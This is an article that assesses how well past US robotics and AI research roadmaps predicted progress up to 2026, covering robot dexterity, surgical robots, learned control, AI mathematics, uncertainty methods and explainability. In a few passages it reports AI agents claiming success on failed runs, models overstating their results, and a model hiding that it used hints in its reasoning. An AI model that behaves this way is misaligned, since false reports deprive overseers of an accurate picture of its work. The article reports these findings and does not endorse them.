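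That is a seller's estimate for a simple task, and moving boxes is much easier than fitting parts together. There seems to be no public survey of how long real factories take to set up assembly, and the planners never defined "basic" assembly, so "partly met" is the firmest verdict possible. The 2020 roadmap evidently did not treat the problem as solved, because it gave set-up time its own heading. It also estimated that industrial robots had reached less than 10% of their potential US market.

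### Better control, simpler hands

The planners were most clearly too optimistic about robot hands. In 2016 Christensen listed dexterous grippers among the areas moving more slowly than expected. Five years later, Christensen and colleagues were still asking for research that would bring robots closer to the dexterity of a young child.

The 2013 roadmap eased the ten-year goal from hands with "tens of" joints to hands with "ten or more". The original goal was still met on time, though only in a laboratory demonstration. In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand with 24 joints turning the faces of a Rubik's Cube. Its dexterity was limited, as it finished 60% of the moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones. "Novel mechanisms and actuators" were expected to make this possible, but OpenAI used a hand that was already on sale and trained a neural network in simulation to control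 it.

The 15-year goal is much more ambitious, combining a sense of touch approaching a person's with skilful handling of the objects that factory workers use. Sensors and many-jointed hands have improved, but a hand that can turn one familiar cube is still far from able to work a shift on an assembly line. Simple hands have proved more useful than the planners expected. For example, the Physical Intelligence robots that tidied unfamiliar homes in 2025 had two-fingered grippers.

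### Robots beside workers and surgeons

Factories used to keep robots behind fences. The 2013 roadmap called for replacing many of the fences by 2018 with safety-certified software that limits where a robot can move. It also proposed checking that the number of lost work days did not rise when robots arrived. By 2020, Christensen and colleagues reported strong growth in robots that work alongside people and wrote that factories no longer needed physical barriers. Fast and heavy robots still generally need them, so that claim is too broad, but the goal of replacing many of the fences was met in ordinary factories, not just in laboratories.

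Robots have only partly met the next goal, due in 2023. They can detect a person and slow down or stop, but the planners wanted them to respond while "maintaining consistent performance", which they cannot do if they keep stopping.

The 2013 roadmap expected that within five years surgical systems would give surgeons full physical feedback, letting them feel what the instruments were touching. SurgRob's *US updates its Robotics Roadmap* (2013), a post on a surgical robotics blog, quotes this goal and complains that the roadmap makes some questionable statements without references. The post may be referring to the overview's unsourced claim that robots can reduce surgical complications by 80%.

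The five-year goal for surgical robots was partly met, six years late. In March 2024, Intuitive, the leading maker of surgical robots, won US clearance for its da Vinci 5, which has instruments that let surgeons feel how hard they are pushing or pulling, but not other sensations such as texture.

Research has moved further towards autonomous surgery, which the 2016 roadmap treated cautiously. The roadmap called for robots that would overcome surgeons' physical limits "while still affording human control over the procedure" (quoted in SurgRob, *2016 U.S. Robotics Roadmap*, 2016). In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal by itself on all eight pig organs tested. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing, and the work is still a long way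 from use in an operating theatre.

### Did the planners foresee learned control?

The surgical robot, OpenAI's hand and the home robots all rely on learned control policies, which are rules that turn what a robot senses into its next movement. Engineers traditionally wrote these rules themselves, using a model of the robot and its surroundings. A learned policy instead comes from training on examples or from trial and error, often in simulation.

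The early planners did expect robots to learn. The 2009 roadmap listed "learning and adaptation" among its ten research areas. The 2013 edition describes learning by demonstration, in which a person performs a task several times, and the robot then repeats it and compares its results with the person's. It says further practice could make the robot faster and more reliable than its teacher. It also gives the right economic reason for robots to learn, which is to avoid the cost of building special surroundings for each one.

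The roadmaps described a robot learning one task from one person on the factory floor, and gave learning about as much space as formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check a design. They did not predict the scale of later robot learning, in which one network learns many tasks from large collections of robot data, or that models trained on text and pictures from the internet would help to control robots. Predicting this would have been remarkable in 2009, three years before deep learning became the dominant approach in computer vision.

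Later editions soon gave learning more attention. In *What to expect for 2020*, a set of slides preparing for the 2020 edition, Christensen wrote that AI and machine learning were "permeating most aspects of robotics". The US roadmap then included dated goals for learning and a section on datasets and benchmarks. In his global roadmap, Christensen writes that large language and vision models gave robot controllers an unprecedented ability to reason about meaning, and he treats these models as a main cause of the past five years' progress.

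## What did the 2019 roadmap expect of AI by 2040, and how does that compare with 2026?

Robots are only a small part of the 2019 roadmap. Gil and Selman organize it by the themes of the three workshops: integrated intelligence, meaningful interaction and self-aware learning. Integrated intelligence includes combining a system's separate skills and giving it a large store of knowledge about the world. Meaningful interaction includes trust between people and machines, and self-aware learning includes adapting when the world changes.

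The participants wrote short stories about the future and asked what research would make the technology in them possible. In one, a mosquito-borne disease spreads around the world in the summer of 2031. AI systems read the medical literature, direct experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and propose a vaccine, and the outbreak is under control within days. In another, a man with Alzheimer's disease can keep living at home because an AI assistant gives him reminders through an earpiece.

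The roadmap has 37 research topics, each with a stretch goal and three sets of milestones. The last set falls after 15 years for most topics, but after 20 years for five of them, including three in robotics. For memory, a typical topic, systems should combine knowledge from different tasks and track how certain it is by 2025. By 2030 they should judge the quality of their sources and notice gaps, and by 2035 they should separate real memories from plausible reconstructions. The stretch goal is a lifelong store of experience that can reorganise itself.

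Even so, the participants did not expect AGI. Gil and Selman write that after 20 years AI will still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". They don't define these capabilities, so nobody can score the forecast strictly. But it already looks much too cautious, because in 2026, with 14 years to go, a single model can hold a conversation, write software and prove new theorems.

### Eight milestones

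Gil and Selman list more than a hundred milestones. The eight below are hand-picked, so the share AI has met is not a success rate for the whole roadmap.

| Milestone | Theme | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots learn complex activities from demonstration and practice | Learning | 2025 | Partly met |
| At least 20% of maintenance and extension happens through users' interaction with the system | Integration | 2025 | Partly met |
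| Researchers have ways to measure uncertainty in basic cases of changed data | Learning | 2025 | Met |
| Systems follow ethical guidelines when "knowingly" trying to persuade | Interaction | 2025 | Too vague to judge |
| Systems reason robustly over millions or billions of facts | Integration | 2025 | Partly met |
| All high-risk uses require interpretable or explainable models | Learning | 2030 | Not met |
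| A system reads a textbook, works the exercises and prepares teaching material | Learning | 2035 | Met by other means |
| Systems discover new causal models worth publishing | Learning | 2040 | Partly met |

### The textbook came before the robots

The textbook milestone belongs to a topic called intermediate representations, the descriptions a system forms between its raw input and its answer. For example, a vision program finds edges and shapes before it names an object. The participants expected robotics to produce the first good representations by 2025, with the help of simulated worlds. They expected conversation to follow by 2030 and textbooks by 2035. Language came first instead, and robots still learn complex activities only in part.

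Mathematics offers much harder tests than a textbook. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The agents had to work through dense text and fill in steps that the human writers had left out, which is roughly what a student does in a good exercise.

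Language models also write lessons and exercises on request. The milestone requires only that a system prepare such material, with no standard for how much students learn from it. So it seems fair to count the milestone as met nine years early, at least for subjects whose books are mostly words and equations. Diagrams are harder, as explained below.

### New theorems, few new causal models

The last milestone in the table is for systems to find new causal models of important physical or social phenomena, and to explain and apply them. A causal model predicts what will happen if someone intervenes. For example, barometer readings help to forecast rain, but a causal model also implies that moving the needle by hand will not change the weather.

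AI has produced publishable mathematics. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November with AI's help. But theorems are checked differently from causal models. Anyone with enough patience, or a proof-checking program, can verify a proof line by line, whereas a new account of a disease has to hold up in experiments.

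The evidence is weaker for research that is harder to check. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the original authors may have been harsh judges because they had already answered the questions themselves.

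However, a study published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026 supports the same conclusion without relying on anyone's taste. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Yet The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model on its own from a loosely worded prompt. Post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant, largely follows known methods, so the agents are evidently much better at carrying out a method than at inventing one.

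The results are somewhat better in the natural sciences. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents matched the published results on a minority of tasks taken from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Matching a known result is easier than discovering a new one, but it is enough to rate the milestone, which is not due until 2040, as "partly met".

### Who maintains the system?

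Under the maintenance milestone, systems should do more of the work themselves, so that they need fewer support staff. At least a fifth of maintenance and extension should happen through ordinary use, without an engineer rebuilding anything.

There is good evidence for the first part. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 455* that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI, and that they increasingly use it to write tests and check the code. But these people are engineers, whereas an ordinary user can tell an assistant to remember a preference, which usually just saves a note for the model to reread later.

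Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI also struggles to learn from experience. No one seems to publish figures on how much maintenance users do, so the 20% target is impossible to check.

The roadmap expected that by 2035 AI systems would need no routine manual inspections, and staff would step in only when the system or its users asked. That would be unwise at present. In one study covered in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, ten models were run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. Engineers who waited for these systems to ask for help would miss most of the failures.

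### Measuring uncertainty when the data change

Machine learning relies on new cases resembling the training data. They don't when, for example, one hospital trains a diagnostic system on its own patients and another uses it on a much older population. Researchers call this mismatch data shift. Gil and Selman wrote that there were "essentially no existing methods" for measuring uncertainty in such conditions.

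In fact, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues had published one in April 2019, four months before the final roadmap. They built on conformal prediction, a technique that holds back some known cases and measures the system's errors on them. It then gives each new prediction a range wide enough to have covered, say, 95% of the held-back cases. To allow for data shift, Tibshirani and colleagues gave each held-back case *x* a weight:

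*w(x)* = frequency of cases like *x* in the new population ÷ their frequency in the old one

If patients over 80 are three times as common at the second hospital as at the first, the method counts errors on those patients three times as much. It needs a good estimate of these ratios, and it assumes that the same symptoms indicate the same diseases at both hospitals. But the milestone required only basic cases, so it was met before the roadmap's period began.

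The 2030 milestone is harder because it includes some errors in the model itself. Clark describes a test of this in which an AI agent must measure how heat moves through an unknown material. The agent has a simulator and the results of one experiment, and it can run four more. It must give a 95% range for each answer, even though the simulator may have the physics wrong, perhaps because the real sample contains a glued joint. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. This result is encouraging for 2030, but one heat experiment tests only a small share of the ways a model can be wrong.

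### Explanation and persuasion

The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest to legally requiring explainable AI in high-risk uses. Its list of such uses includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the concern is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. For uses such as hiring and exams, the delay is 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The rules for AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

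Both dates still fall before 2030, so the delay matters less than what the Act requires. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results, and people have a right to an explanation of some decisions. The Act does not require a model that a person can inspect and understand, and it applies only to the EU market.

Gil and Selman also held that a good explanation lets a person predict how the system would respond if the question changed. Language models explain themselves fluently, but their explanations can fail this test. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time, so someone reading its reasoning usually could not have known that removing the hint could change the answer.

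Persuasion is even harder to score. The roadmap gives the example of a robot health coach whose owner uses its influence to sell expensive meal plans. One milestone for 2025 is systems that generate persuasive arguments, and another is systems that follow ethical guidelines when they knowingly persuade. Gil and Selman don't specify which guidelines, or how to tell whether an AI system is persuading knowingly. The EU has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025, but the ban doesn't show that systems comply. In a 2025 study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

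### How reliable is "robust"?

Today's models can draw on far more than a million facts, but it is doubtful whether they reason "robustly", as the reasoning milestone requires. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Even a system that makes independent mistakes on just 3% of tries will get five in a row right only about 86% of the time.

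Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on that exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferences about things the picture did not show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual skills, the best model was 27.5% accurate at counting.

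Models do at least as well as people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on questions such as which object is closer to another, compared with 87.2% for people, and its lead was larger on questions about whether objects were within a given distance. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different sets of questions. But a model that judges distances better than a person and cannot reliably count is a poor fit for the roadmap's idea of a system with a model of its own competence, and its users can't easily guess where it will fail.

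### The planned route and the actual one

Gil and Selman put much of their hope in knowledge that machines could look up and reason about. They estimated that everyday cultural knowledge amounts to about a billion facts, and their stretch goal was for open repositories to hold more than that. The goal was modest in one respect, since they also cited reports that Google's private Knowledge Graph already held 70 billion assertions. They expected causal models to help systems make sense of the facts, with models at the level of elementary school science by 2025 and high-school models by 2030. The high-school models would enable AI to read and analyse scientific papers.

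They also wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic knowledge, meaning explicit statements that a program can reason with. In their example, a neural network might store the word "duck" as 300 numbers, which work well for translation but don't obviously contain the fact that ducks are waterfowl. A hybrid system would also store that fact explicitly.

Developers build large language models in a simpler way. They train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further with people's ratings and with problems whose answers a computer can check. Nobody enters the fact that ducks are waterfowl, but a network that has learned it can better predict how a sentence beginning "Ducks, geese and other" continues. The network stores facts, grammar and habits of reasoning in the same set of numbers, without separate modules, so the facts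 are hard to inspect or correct. A curated knowledge base would have made both easy.

Gil and Selman already mention attention mechanisms, the technique that made this possible. These mechanisms let a network weigh the relevance of different parts of its input and are central to modern language models, but the example Gil and Selman give is forecasting traffic jams. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs, in February 2019, a month after the last workshop and six months before the final report.

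The roadmap was also wrong about who would pursue long-term research. It describes industry as driven largely by practical, near-term problems and universities as the place for fundamental, long-term questions. Yet companies made the biggest long-term bet, on training ever larger general models. Every model on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to late 2024 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

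### What the planners could say in reply

The planners could fairly say that they were setting research priorities, not making predictions. Gil and Selman's hopes for human–AI interaction came with the condition "if research is properly supported", and the support fell well short of what they asked for. That shortfall may explain why some milestones are late, but not why others came early, without the national infrastructure that the planners thought AI needed.

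The 2019 roadmap's goals for trust and robustness have lasted better than its methods. Its self-aware learning theme was meant to address the sort of problem that appears when AI agents report success after failing, or when explanations leave out the real reason for an answer. More capable systems still have these problems, which matter more now that people give AI systems days of work to do alone.

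The planners were also partly right about integration. Today's agents are no longer just neural networks, because they also search documents, run programs and use other software. Mathematics is the best example. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A neural network finds the argument and a symbolic program verifies it, so the two effectively form a hybrid system. The connection is simpler than the planners expected, because the network just writes code that the checker can read. Gil and Selman had called it an open question whether the best design would be modular or homogeneous, but in their first integration milestone, due in 2025, they assumed that engineers would build AI systems from off-the-shelf components.
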